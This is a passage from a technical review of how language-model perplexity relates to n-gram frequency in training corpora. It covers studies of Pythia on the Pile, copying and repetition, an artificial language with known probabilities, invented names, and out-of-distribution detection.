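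### Agreement on different tasks

The type of text matters too. In July 2024, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, measured agreement between Pythia and the Pile on four tasks. They wanted to capture associations between a question and its answer, which may be far apart in a document. They therefore looked for pairs of related n-grams, one from the question and one from the answer, and estimated the probability of the answer's n-gram from how often the two occur in the same document:

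$$P(s^y \mid s^x) = \frac{\text{number of co-occurrences of } s^x \text{ and } s^y}{\text{number of occurrences of } s^x}$$

Here $s^x$ is the n-gram from the question and $s^y$ is the n-gram from the answer. Agreement is the Spearman correlation between these probabilities and the model's own.

| Task | Agreement with the corpus | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | strongest of the four | rises |
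| MMLU (exam questions) | weaker | falls |
| WMT (translation) | not significant | more word pairs that the Pile lacks |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | not significant | rankings diverge further |

On TriviaQA, the correlation was above 0.35 with pairs of 3-grams but below 0.25 with pairs of 5-grams. On MMLU, the correlation was also highest at n = 3 for questions that mainly test knowledge, but it was highest at n = 5 for those that require reasoning. The choice of n therefore affects which tasks appear to depend most on the corpus.

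Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary consecutive sequences, using infini-gram to find the longest matching context. With this measure, agreement fell with model size even on TriviaQA, so the growing agreement on factual questions appears only when the counts link the question with its answer.

They interpret weak agreement as generalisation. This is plausible for translation, where the models improved with size, but less convincing for GSM8K, where the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. A model that is mostly guessing would also disagree with the corpus. Pythia's results on mathematics may not apply to models that can solve such problems, and the finding is best read as evidence about small models of that period.

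### Applying one validation to another model

These results suggest that a correlation between perplexity and n-gram counts for one model and one n may not hold for a larger model or another n. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared the perplexity of whole statements with their log-average counts.

The two measures could correlate less strongly on statements than on single words, especially for models that make good use of long contexts. If the words in a statement were independent of one another, averaging over them would not change the correlation. In real text, though, once the earlier words have made the topic clear, a model may give all the later words higher probabilities than their 5-gram probabilities, and these differences accumulate in the average instead of cancelling out.

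Using raw counts of long n-grams doesn't avoid the problem of model size, even though large and small models agree about equally well with long n-grams. The log count of a 6-gram is a constant plus the log-probabilities of its six tokens. The first token has no context, so its log-probability is the log of its frequency. The second token's is a 2-gram log-probability, and only the last token's uses all five preceding tokens. A 6-gram count therefore includes the frequencies of short sequences, and larger models' predictions move away from these. Haller and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 with 6-grams for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the correlation could well be weaker for their 70-billion-parameter Llama.

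The size of the difference is hard to predict. Among the Pythia models, the correlation with word frequency changed little above a few billion parameters, so the difference may be small. Pythia would be a good family for measuring it, because all its models were trained on the Pile, which infini-gram can search. A researcher could count the 6-grams in one set of statements once, then correlate the counts with the perplexity from each model size.

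## Confident model output that the corpus does not contain

A model can give very low perplexity to a word sequence that never occurs in its training corpus. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) looked for such sequences in text generated by Pythia-6.9B. Earlier researchers had suggested that a long run of confident predictions means the model is either copying its training data or stuck in repetition. If so, most confident runs that aren't repetitive should appear in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus.

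### Searching the Pile for confident windows

Wuhrmann and colleagues took a passage of 20 to 40 tokens from each of 160 Wikipedia articles in the Pile, with 40 articles on each of four technical topics. They had the model continue each passage five times and kept every run of at least six tokens in which each token had a probability of 0.9 or more. They then divided the runs into overlapping windows of six tokens. Each window has a perplexity of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and the lowest possible perplexity is 1. They used infini-gram to count how often each window occurs in the Pile.

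The 0.9 threshold is slightly less strict than it looks. It applies to probabilities after temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores $z$ by a setting $T$:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Wuhrmann and colleagues used $T = 0.7$, which raises the probability of tokens that are already likely. If only two tokens were possible, an unscaled probability of 0.82 would become 0.9.

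Only 1,909 of the 4,701 windows, or 41%, occurred anywhere in the Pile.

| Topic | Windows | Never in the Pile | 1 to 4 times | 5 to 49 times | Over 50 times | Repeats the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 62% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 32% |
| Drugs | 988 | 33% | 7.5% | 9.3% | 50% | 7.9% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 64% | 7.7% | 11% | 17% | 29% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 75% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 8% | 15% |

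Wuhrmann and colleagues call the four count bands synthetic coherence, memorization, segmental replication and frequently encountered text. They chose the thresholds of 5 and 50 arbitrarily. A low count is weak evidence of memorization. One of their examples from the memorization band is "alcohol, sugar, water, and", which a model could easily write without having memorized any document.

They attribute the high match rate for drugs, 67%, to the many biomedical papers in the Pile. Tokenization may also contribute, because long drug names split into many tokens. One of their examples from the top band is "synthetic cannabinoid.", and a window that short is more likely to have matches than one of six whole words.

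The share of missing windows overstates how much of the text is new. Suppose a 12-token run consists of two common six-token phrases that never occur side by side in the corpus. The run has seven windows, and the five that cross the join all have a count of zero. The windows are also far from independent, since all 4,701 came from about 580 runs, judging by the average run length.

Some of the zero counts may also be wrong, because Pythia and the index split text into tokens differently. A window that begins partway through a word may have no match even if the Pile contains the text. Wuhrmann and colleagues recommend using one tokenizer for both. The later tracing method in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) uses Llama-2's tokenizer for both the generated text and the index.

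### How context makes a rare sequence predictable

Tokenizer mismatches and overlapping windows probably don't explain all the missing text, and there is a simple reason to expect some of it. The count of a 6-gram depends on how probable the sequence is on its own, while its perplexity in a passage depends on how probable it is after everything before it. Write $x$ for the window and $c$ for the earlier text:

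$$-\log_2 P(x \mid c) = -\log_2 P(x) - \log_2 \frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x)}$$

The first term on the right is the window's total surprisal without the context. The second subtracts the context's contribution. If the model's probabilities roughly match the corpus, the expected count is $|D| \times P(x)$, which depends only on the first term.

The Pile has about 300 billion tokens, or roughly $2^{38}$. A six-token window with a surprisal of 45 bits without the earlier text has an expected count of $2^{-7}$, or 1/128, so the Pile probably doesn't contain it. If the earlier text reduces the surprisal by 44 bits, the six tokens have only one bit between them, and their perplexity is about 1.12.

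One of the windows with no match in the Pile is "the exchanged keys are computationally indistinguishable from". In a passage about proving that a key exchange is secure, there may still be few plausible next words at each step.

Wuhrmann and colleagues measured how predictable a window is on its own by recalculating its perplexity without the preceding text. They call the result standalone perplexity.

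A window of text with low perplexity in context may be predictable on its own or only because of the text before it. Measuring its perplexity without that context distinguishes the two cases. Among windows with no match in the Pile, this standalone perplexity varied widely and was sometimes very high, but even the highest-scoring examples, such as "a sudden influx of fast neutrons", were coherent.

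The average standalone score for genetics was 8.5, but it is unclear from the published table whether this is the perplexity or its base-2 logarithm. If it were the perplexity, a typical window would have a probability of about 1 in 380,000 and should occur about 800,000 times in the Pile. But 64% of the genetics windows never occur there, so 8.5 is more likely the logarithm, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 360, compared with at most 1.11 in context.

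It therefore makes sense for a researcher who wants a substitute for n-gram counts to measure a statement's perplexity without any preceding text. But if the perplexity is low in context and high alone, the difference doesn't show whether the context helped by establishing the topic or by containing the same words.

### Copying from the prompt

About 21% of the windows repeated part of the prompt. The prompts came from the Pile, so an exact copy of six prompt tokens should have at least one match there. This copying raises the share of windows found in the corpus, and Wuhrmann and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of prompts inflates some counts.

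If all the prompt-repeating windows are among those with matches, as the paper's description suggests, removing them leaves about 860 matches in 3,650 windows. The match rate then falls from 41% to about 24%, and for genetics from 36% to 10%.

A language model's attention heads are components that pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of them, called induction heads, help the model copy text. If the current token has occurred before in the text, an induction head raises the probability of the token that followed it there. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes these heads as a central copying mechanism. The standard test for induction heads uses a sequence of random tokens, repeated once, which a model can copy even if the sequence isn't in its training corpus. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), switching off 32 such heads made three models paraphrase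 a text instead of copying it.

A language model can predict a passage confidently after seeing it just once earlier in its context. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, presented passages of 40 to 100 words several times in a row to people and to GPT-2. The model's predictions were nearly perfect from the second presentation on, while people improved only modestly. On one passage, the correlation between the model's accuracy and people's fell from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second. Perplexity is low on the second presentation because the model has already seen the passage in the first, and it would be much the same however rare the passage was in the corpus.

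A model can also repeat its own earlier output, which may not occur in the corpus. In one continuation about cryptography, Pythia condensed the prompt into a new sentence, "Standards provide a focus for cryptanalysis", and later wrote it again. The repetition can have very low perplexity even if the Pile doesn't contain the sentence.

Repetition loops are the extreme case. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a model sentences, each followed by repeated copies. In the first copy, more than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability than in the original, and the probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. This happened even with sentences of random tokens. Immediate repeats make up only 0.02% of the sentences in Wikitext-103, the model's training corpus, so their frequency can't explain the effect.

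Loops are easy to trigger when a model always picks the most probable token. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) had a Pythia model continue 16,000 sentence openings from the Pile this way, and 82% led to loops. Standalone perplexity, which is computed without the preceding text, doesn't solve this problem. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that it was surprisingly low for repetitive output.

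### Model size and temperature

Wuhrmann and colleagues repeated the genetics experiment with seven sizes of Pythia:

| Model | Windows | Found in the Pile | Repeats the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 8,528 | 34% | 1% |
| 160M | 3,676 | 36% | 12% |
| 410M | 2,274 | 31% | 21% |
| 1B | 2,766 | 32% | 27% |
| 1.4B | 2,123 | 32% | 16% |
| 2.8B | 1,714 | 28% | 23% |
| 6.9B | 1,337 | 36% | 29% |

Larger models produced fewer confident windows, but the share found in the Pile hardly changed. The share that repeated the prompt rose unevenly from 1% to 29%. Removing those windows, on the same assumption as before, gives a match rate of 33% for the smallest model and 10% for the largest. The lower rate would fit the finding that larger models' predictions agree less with the counts of short sequences, but the rate varies too much across the intermediate sizes to show a steady decline.

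Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 increased the number of windows from 1,337 to 8,787, while the share found stayed between 31% and 36%. Some of the increase comes from the definition of a confident token. At a temperature of 0.2, with only two possible tokens, an unscaled probability of 0.61 passes the 0.9 threshold. Low temperatures also led to more repetition.

### Comparison with other text

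Wuhrmann and colleagues didn't search for less confident windows or for human writing, so their 41% can't show whether confidence makes a match more or less likely. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, provide both kinds of comparison for Pythia. They measured the share of n-grams that never occur in the Pile, first in 500 texts that Pythia-12B wrote without a prompt, and then in Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected:

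| Length of n-gram | Absent in Pythia-12B's text | Absent in later human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Almost any text is new if $n$ is large enough, so a 6-gram missing from the corpus isn't remarkable in itself. Model output was slightly more novel than human text for n-grams of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones. Larger models produced less novel text. The longest match with the corpus ending at each token averaged 4.2 tokens for the 70M model and 6.2 for the 12B model, compared with 4.7 for human text.

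Lowering the temperature to 0.5 also made the output less novel, reducing the share of new 10-grams from 93% to 71%. The match rate in the genetics experiment probably stayed flat because it covers only confident windows, whereas Merrill and colleagues counted every n-gram.

They also tested whether the model predicts an n-gram's last token better when the n-gram occurs in the Pile, using 5,000 documents from the Pile's validation set, which developers keep out of training. They compared tokens that completed an n-gram found in the training data with tokens that followed a sequence of $n-1$ tokens found there but formed a new n-gram. Average surprisal was lower for the first group at every n-gram length, and about half as high for n-grams longer than ten tokens. Surprisal was also lower for more frequent n-grams.

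Part of the difference for long n-grams may come from duplicates, because a quarter of the validation documents share a 50-token sequence with the training data. But *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) also found, in a different test, that 50-character snippets that occurred in a large web corpus had lower perplexity, on average, than snippets that did not.

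So confidence and presence in the corpus go together on average. Most confident 6-grams can still be absent from the corpus, because absent 6-grams may be much more common overall. If a quarter of all the 6-grams in a model's output occurred in the corpus, and these were twice as likely as the others to be confident, only 40% of the confident 6-grams would have a match.

The choice of human text affects such comparisons. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (October 2026) reported that 1.4% of the 13-grams written by the small version of GPT-2 occurred in an index of two million web documents, compared with 2.7% for human text. The human text came from the same web collection as the index and shared quotations and boilerplate with it, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that models are less novel than people at such lengths. Merrill and colleagues likewise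 found Pythia's output more novel than the Pile's own validation text.

### Near-copies and predictable patterns

Searching the corpus for a model's output can't show whether the model would have been as confident without a particular passage. To test this, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found about 152,000 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half it could reproduce exactly when given the first. They then deleted these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

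The new model still completed up to 40% of them word for word, although each full sequence now had a count of zero. That share fell to about 1% when the researchers also deleted every stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence. Every completed sequence that they searched for in the corpus had near-duplicates there. Under the strictest filter, the sequences still completed were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

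The 1% from the retraining experiment is consistent with the 59% of windows that Wuhrmann and colleagues did not find in the corpus. The retraining experiment tested whether a model could reproduce 25 particular tokens, while Pythia could generate any text and needed only six confident tokens in a row to produce a window.

Exact counts also miss paraphrases, a problem Gonen and colleagues had when they searched for prompts. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares text by meaning. It checks the output of SmolLM, a family of small open models, against its entire training corpus, and uses new human writing to calibrate the similarity scores. By this measure, the models drew on their training data over much longer stretches than exact matching had suggested. Some of Pythia's windows with no exact match may also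 restate something in the Pile, although this study compared passages of at least 50 tokens and didn't measure perplexity.

Davydov and colleagues also found that SmolLM's output was less similar to the corpus when it continued a 1,000-token human passage than when it wrote without a prompt. They suggest that the passage narrows the range of topics, while unprompted text reflects the training data more directly. The same effect could make windows absent from the corpus more common in Pythia's continuations of specialised articles than in its unprompted text.

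## Rare sequences, invented names and shifted datasets

N-gram frequency and perplexity can both be wrong about how unfamiliar a text is, even when they agree. To check them, researchers need texts whose rarity or origin they know independently. They have obtained these by generating an artificial language, inventing names, and taking text from a different source than the model's training data.

### A language with known probabilities

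Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so nobody can say directly whether a model's estimate of it is too low. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* avoids this problem by using a language model as the language. The researchers trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and had it generate new ones. The true probability of a sentence in this artificial language is simply the probability under the generating model. They then trained new models on a million generated sentences and tested them on 500,000 others, using this measure of error:

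$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x)$$

Here $p_L(x)$ is the true probability of the sentence $x$, and $p_M(x)$ is the new model's estimate. A negative error means the model underestimates the sentence's probability.

Counts of whole sentences can't measure how unfamiliar a rare sentence is, as some of the generated sentences show. The question "so what's going to happen?" has a true log-probability of −17.4, or about one in 36 million, so a sample of 30 million sentences would contain it 0.8 times on average. A sentence about being excited to help has a log-probability of −29.4, and an odd one about fisheries and a financial crisis has −41.5. Both will have a count of zero in any realistic sample, although the first is about 180,000 times as probable as the second. A language model can rank them correctly, but only if its estimates are sound for sentences it has never processed.

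Both GPT-2 and an older type of network, the LSTM, underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the error grew faster and faster as the sentences became rarer. The medium-sized GPT-2 did slightly better than the small one, but the difference was usually within the margin of error.

Some underestimation is unavoidable. Averaged over sentences drawn from the language, the error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_L}\left[\log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x)\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_M) \le 0$$

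where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero only if they are identical, so every imperfect model has a negative average error. The more informative result is that the error depends on rarity.

This error may matter less for perplexity, because it is measured over the whole sentence, while perplexity is an average per token. Long sentences tend to be rare, and small errors add up over their many tokens. If every token's log-probability were too low by the same amount, every perplexity would be too high by the same factor, and the ranking of sentences would still be correct. The researchers tested whether sentence length could explain the errors by multiplying the average error per token by the length of the sentence. The actual errors for longer sentences were larger than this predicts, so at least some of the distortion probably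 carries over to perplexity.

### What more training data changes

After about five passes through the training sentences, the medium-sized GPT-2 assigned them almost exactly their true probabilities, including the rare ones. It still made errors on new sentences, and the gap in error between common and rare ones did not close. Two sentences with the same true probability can therefore have different perplexities if only one was in the training data. This makes perplexity a worse estimate of the underlying distribution but a better proxy for counts, which also depend on what happened to be in the corpus.

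To test whether more data would help, the researchers trained models on 500,000 new sentences in each of 60 rounds, 30 million in total. The errors shrank at first and then levelled off for most of the range. The medium GPT-2's average perplexity on held-out sentences fell from 25.4 after one million sentences to 21.6 after 30 million, while the LSTM's fell from 36.5 to 35.0. Starting from the published GPT-2 models, which had already been trained extensively on web text, did not remove the underestimation either.

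The corpus of thirty million sentences and these models are both tiny by current standards, so the errors might level off much lower in a modern model. The artificial language is also probably less structured than English, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Too much probability for scrambled text

The probabilities of all possible sequences add up to 1, so a model that underestimates the probability of real sentences must overestimate the probability of other sequences. To find those sequences, the researchers made 30 successive random edits to each test sentence by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. This produced 15 million sequences. The model's probability estimates were about right after a few edits and too high after more. They were also too high for most strings of random tokens.

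This could make perplexity rank texts in the wrong order. Suppose a natural sentence and a scrambled one each have 20 tokens and a true log-probability of −60, or a perplexity of about 20. If the model estimates −66 for the natural sentence and −50 for the scrambled one, their perplexities are 27 and 12, and the scrambled sentence looks more familiar. The sizes of these errors are invented, but their directions match the experiment.

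Perplexity may therefore understate how strange garbled text is, compared with text that is unusual but well formed. N-gram counts distinguish the two better. The sentence about the fisheries contains "in the midst of a global financial crisis", whose 6-grams are common, but thirty random edits would destroy nearly all such matches. If the result holds for larger models, the most heavily damaged statements in Haller and colleagues' study of typos may be less like the corpus than their perplexity suggests.

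The models' errors were also larger when the artificial language was more predictable. The researchers varied its predictability by changing the temperature at which they generated sentences. They concluded that language models tend to spread probability too evenly over possible sequences.

### Invented names and fictional ones

Researchers can also test real models on names that almost certainly weren't in their training data. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) did this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, using 21 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They tested whether unfamiliar claims disturb a model's judgements about what is true more than familiar ones do.

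The statements are simple claims about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Some are true or false claims about real things. Fictional statements, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, come from books, films, games and invented languages. Synthetic statements use names that a program made up, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates.

The program builds each name letter by letter, using a table of how often each letter follows another in existing names, so the results look plausible. It made one set of synthetic names from the letter patterns of the real names and another from those of the fictional names. Dies and colleagues then used databases, automatic tagging and web searches to find and remove any name that already existed.

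They did not count any of the names in a training corpus. They treated the way they had built the statements as evidence of familiarity, then checked it against the models' own probabilities. For each statement, they averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the names or terms it is about, leaving out the words that all statements share. These are the averages over the 21 models:

| Subject | True | False | Fictional | Synthetic |
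|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Medical uses | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Word definitions | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

For cities, the gap between synthetic names and everything else appears in every model. The average token probability ranges from 0.018 to 0.027 for synthetic names and from 0.137 to 0.282 for the others. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean. An average of 0.02 therefore means a perplexity of at least 50, while an average of 0.17 allows a perplexity as low as about 6.

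A web search found no existing uses of the synthetic names, so their corpus counts should be close to zero. The models also give them low probabilities, as expected if perplexity tracks frequency. But this tests only names that are nearly absent from the corpus, not whether probability distinguishes a name that occurs a hundred times from one that occurs ten thousand times.

### Why a fictional city can be familiar

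Bikini Bottom is a fictional city, but many web pages discuss the cartoon set there. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting these pages just as it does for predicting an atlas. Text about the city is therefore familiar to the model and should have high n-gram counts and low perplexity, even though its claims are false of the real world.

The figure for fictional cities may also be high because many of them are set in real places. The dataset puts Quahog in Rhode Island, for example, and a model may easily predict "Rhode Island" even if it has learned nothing about Quahog. In the medical statements, where both the drug and the disease are usually invented, the fictional average is only about twice the synthetic one. Some of those names come from a humorous guide to imaginary diseases, which few web pages are likely to discuss, so the "fictional" label covers both famous and obscure names.

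The true and false statements in the table have almost the same averages, probably because of the dataset's design rather than because the model's probabilities don't depend on truth. About half of the statements are negated. The true ones include both "Surat is in India" and "Palembang is not in the Dominican Republic", while the false ones negate correct city-country pairs or affirm incorrect ones. Correct and incorrect pairs are about equally common in both groups, so any preference for correct pairs largely cancels out.

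Like the log-average count, these averages depend mostly on the largest values. If a name has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001, the mean is 0.45, although the perplexity is 105. A famous name that splits into several tokens can have a high mean because its later tokens are easy to predict, as "Bottom" probably is after "Bikini". The high mean does reflect that the model recognises the name, but it hides how surprising the first token was.

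Dies and colleagues then tested how stable the models' judgements were. They put 100 statements of one kind before a question about whether a real statement is true, and measured the share of true statements that a model stopped accepting. For cities, the median share was 0.51 or 0.53 after synthetic statements, depending on the set, and 0.27 after fictional ones. For word definitions, it was 0.49 or 0.67 after synthetic statements and 0.34 after fictional ones. This fits the idea that unfamiliar content is more disruptive. But the models could also answer that a statement was neither true nor false, and a hundred nonsense statements may simply prompt them to give that answer more often.

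When Dies and colleagues instead retrained probes with the synthetic or fictional statements labelled as true, the changes were small. For cities the order was reversed, with 271 true statements lost in the fictional condition and about 100 in each synthetic one.

An open corpus would make a direct comparison with counts easy. A researcher could look up each fictional name in Dolma and test an OLMo model on it. Counting the names alone would be best, because a 6-gram that includes "is located in" may be missing from the corpus even for a well-known city.

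### New styles and new subjects

Whole datasets offer another independent check, because researchers know where the texts came from. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares two ways to recognise texts from outside a given dataset. One uses the perplexity of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on that dataset, and the other uses the confidence of a classifier trained on the same data, on the assumption that low confidence indicates an unfamiliar text. Here, a text is out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning dataset, not the pre-training corpus.

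A higher AUC means that the method was better at telling outside texts from the dataset's own:

| Dataset | Outside texts | Main difference | AUC, perplexity | AUC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | length and form | 0.969 | 0.826 |
| IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews | what people review | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | MNLI sentence pairs | genre | 0.967 | 0.756 |
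| Five news categories | 36 other categories | topic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four classes in DBPedia | ten other classes | topic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| IMDB film reviews | the same kind, edited to reverse the verdict | a few key words | 0.535 | 0.637 |

Perplexity did better than classifier confidence in 11 of the 12 comparisons that mainly involved a change of style or source, with an average AUC of 0.88 against 0.67. Classifier confidence did better in both comparisons where the outside texts came from the same source but belonged to new categories.

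The two rows for unedited IMDB reviews show how much form matters. Perplexity separates the two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, much better than it separates film reviews from Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Length alone can't explain this, because the AUC is just as high, at 0.979, when the model is fine-tuned on SST-2 and the longer IMDB reviews are the outside texts.

This is probably because perplexity averages over every token. Suppose a 100-token article moves to a new topic, and this adds 2 nats of surprisal to ten of its tokens. The average rises by 0.2 nats, and perplexity by 22%. A change of style that adds only 0.5 nats to every token raises perplexity by 65%. A classifier has the opposite bias, because it needs only the features that distinguish one label from another and can ignore style.

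A text's words still carry information about its topic. For DBPedia, a simple classifier that used only which words a text contains reached an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.754 for perplexity. The comparison is unfair because the researchers trained the classifier on labelled examples of the outside texts. But the result suggests that word counts from the dataset itself might recognise a new subject better than perplexity, at least when the subject has its own vocabulary. For the news categories, even the classifier reached only 0.720.

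Small changes are hard to detect by perplexity. When the outside texts were sentence pairs with a spelling error in one word, the AUC was 0.439, slightly worse than guessing. An error should raise a sentence's perplexity, so some other difference between the datasets probably pushed the AUC below 0.5. Haller and colleagues found a clear effect of typos because they compared versions of the same statements. When different sentences are compared, the ordinary variation in their perplexity can easily hide the effect of one misspelt word.

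### Perplexity and embedding distance

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) judged perplexity much less favourably in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They studied a document summarisation model and an English-to-French translation model. The summariser was fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and they tested whether various scores could tell XSum articles from other documents.

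The perplexity here is computed on the summary the model writes, not on the document. It measures how confident the model is in its own output, so its failures don't show that the document's perplexity would fail.

As an alternative, Ren and colleagues used the model's internal representation. They averaged the activations of the final layer over all tokens to get a single embedding, $z$. They then measured how far it lies from the embeddings of the training data:

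$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's embedding is from the average training embedding, $\mu$. It uses $\Sigma$, which describes how the training embeddings vary, so a difference counts for less in directions where they vary a lot. The relative distance is this distance minus the text's distance from a broad sample of web text. A high relative distance means that the text is closer to general web text than to the training data.

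| Outside documents | N-gram overlap with XSum (%) | AUC, perplexity | AUC, relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 6.2 | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Newsroom (news) | 5.3 | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Reddit TIFU (personal stories) | 2.8 | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| ForumSum (forum conversations) | 2.7 | 0.800 | 0.993 |
| SAMSum (chat conversations) | 1.2 | 0.851 | 0.998 |

The relative distances in the table are computed from the embeddings of the summaries, so both scores describe the model's output. Perplexity was lower on average for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than for summaries of XSum articles, which is why its AUC is below 0.5.

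One possible reason is copying, which lowers perplexity no matter how unfamiliar the document is. For an article about the football manager Stuart McCall, the summariser repeated one of the article's sentences word for word. The model can also output a stock phrase. For two CNN and Daily Mail articles, one about a man who fled from police into a creek and one about a skull-shaped crisp, the whole summary was "All images are copyrighted".

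### N-gram overlap on the same datasets

Ren and colleagues used n-gram overlap only to show that some datasets are nearer to the training data than others, but their figures can also be used to compare it with perplexity. The overlap is the share of distinct n-grams that two datasets have in common, combined over lengths from one to four. Its correlation with the AUC of perplexity across the datasets is −0.88. Perplexity is poor at recognising individual outside documents, but it orders the datasets roughly as n-gram overlap does. With only five datasets, though, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.99 to −0.01.

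The translation results are less encouraging. Across nine outside datasets, the correlation with n-gram overlap is only −0.35 for the perplexity of the output, compared with −0.92 for the relative embedding distance of the English input. One dataset, of legal texts, strongly influences these numbers, but the contrast is similar without it, at −0.24 and −0.82.

No method identified the legal texts as out-of-distribution, and perplexity and relative distance both had an AUC of 0.39. But 48.8% of the distinct words in these texts also occur in the sample of training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out text from the training source itself. The model also translated them better than any other dataset. The methods were arguably right, because the legal texts come from a different source but are not unfamiliar in any useful sense. A dataset's origin is therefore also an imperfect standard for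 judging whether its text is unfamiliar.

### Perplexity as a guide to quality

Ren and colleagues also tested whether low perplexity indicates a good summary. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5, for 100 documents from each of four datasets. The researchers compared the ratings with perplexity by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A positive value here means that summaries with lower perplexity had better ratings:

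| Documents | Average rating (out of 1) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | 0.698 | 0.256 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.624 | 0.186 |
| Reddit TIFU | 0.450 | 0.081 |
| SAMSum | 0.376 | 0.068 |
| All four | – | 0.300 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.256 means that perplexity puts about 63% of pairs in the right order. At 0.068, the figure is 53%, hardly better than chance. With 100 documents, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so the values for Reddit and SAMSum are compatible with no relationship. The fall from 0.256 to 0.068 is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

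The correlation over all four datasets (0.300) is higher than in any single one because it also reflects differences between datasets. Chat conversations have higher perplexity and worse summaries than BBC articles, so a measure that could only tell the two apart would still predict quality to some extent. A researcher who reported only the overall correlation would miss that perplexity is a very weak predictor of which chat summaries are good.

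The decline was smaller in translation, where the researchers used an automatic quality score. The correlation was 0.309 on held-out text from the training source and about 0.22 on four of the outside datasets, but it was higher on the legal texts (0.389) and noisy Reddit comments (0.341).

### When high probability is not typical

Nalisnick and colleagues argued that the most probable outputs of a distribution need not be typical of it. The result on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where perplexity made outside text look more familiar than the training data, is one example. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* gives a clearer one. Its model was fine-tuned on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. In the outside pairs, the second sentence repeated the first with one word replaced by its opposite. Perplexity's AUC was 0.045, so an outside pair had lower perplexity than an MNLI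 pair about 95% of the time. The repetition made the outside pairs easy to predict, even though they are nothing like ordinary MNLI pairs.

One reply is to look for perplexity that is unusual in either direction. If log perplexity follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both datasets, and $a$ is the AUC of the ordinary test, then a test based on distance from the training average has an AUC of

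$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

This raises the AUC of 0.045 to 0.91. But it leaves the AUC for CNN and Daily Mail articles near chance, moving it from 0.424 to 0.51, and it does worse than the ordinary test when outside texts have only moderately high perplexity. The AUC for new news categories would fall from 0.60 to 0.52. The two-sided test is also weak on short statements. If the surprisals of tokens are independent with a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, their average over 15 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.65, so ordinary statements will often have perplexities half or twice the usual value.

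Researchers can also correct for how probable a text is in general by comparing its probability under the model of interest with its probability under a background model trained on broader text. This helps because a short, plain sentence has a low perplexity under almost any model. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work in which this correction improved detection, and their relative distance applies the same idea to embeddings. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, subtracting the background distance raised the AUC of the input embedding from 0.651 to 0.828.

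The correction works because the training dataset is narrow and the background is broad. It is much harder to apply to a statement's distance from a pre-training corpus, because that corpus covers a large part of the web and there is no obviously broader background to subtract.

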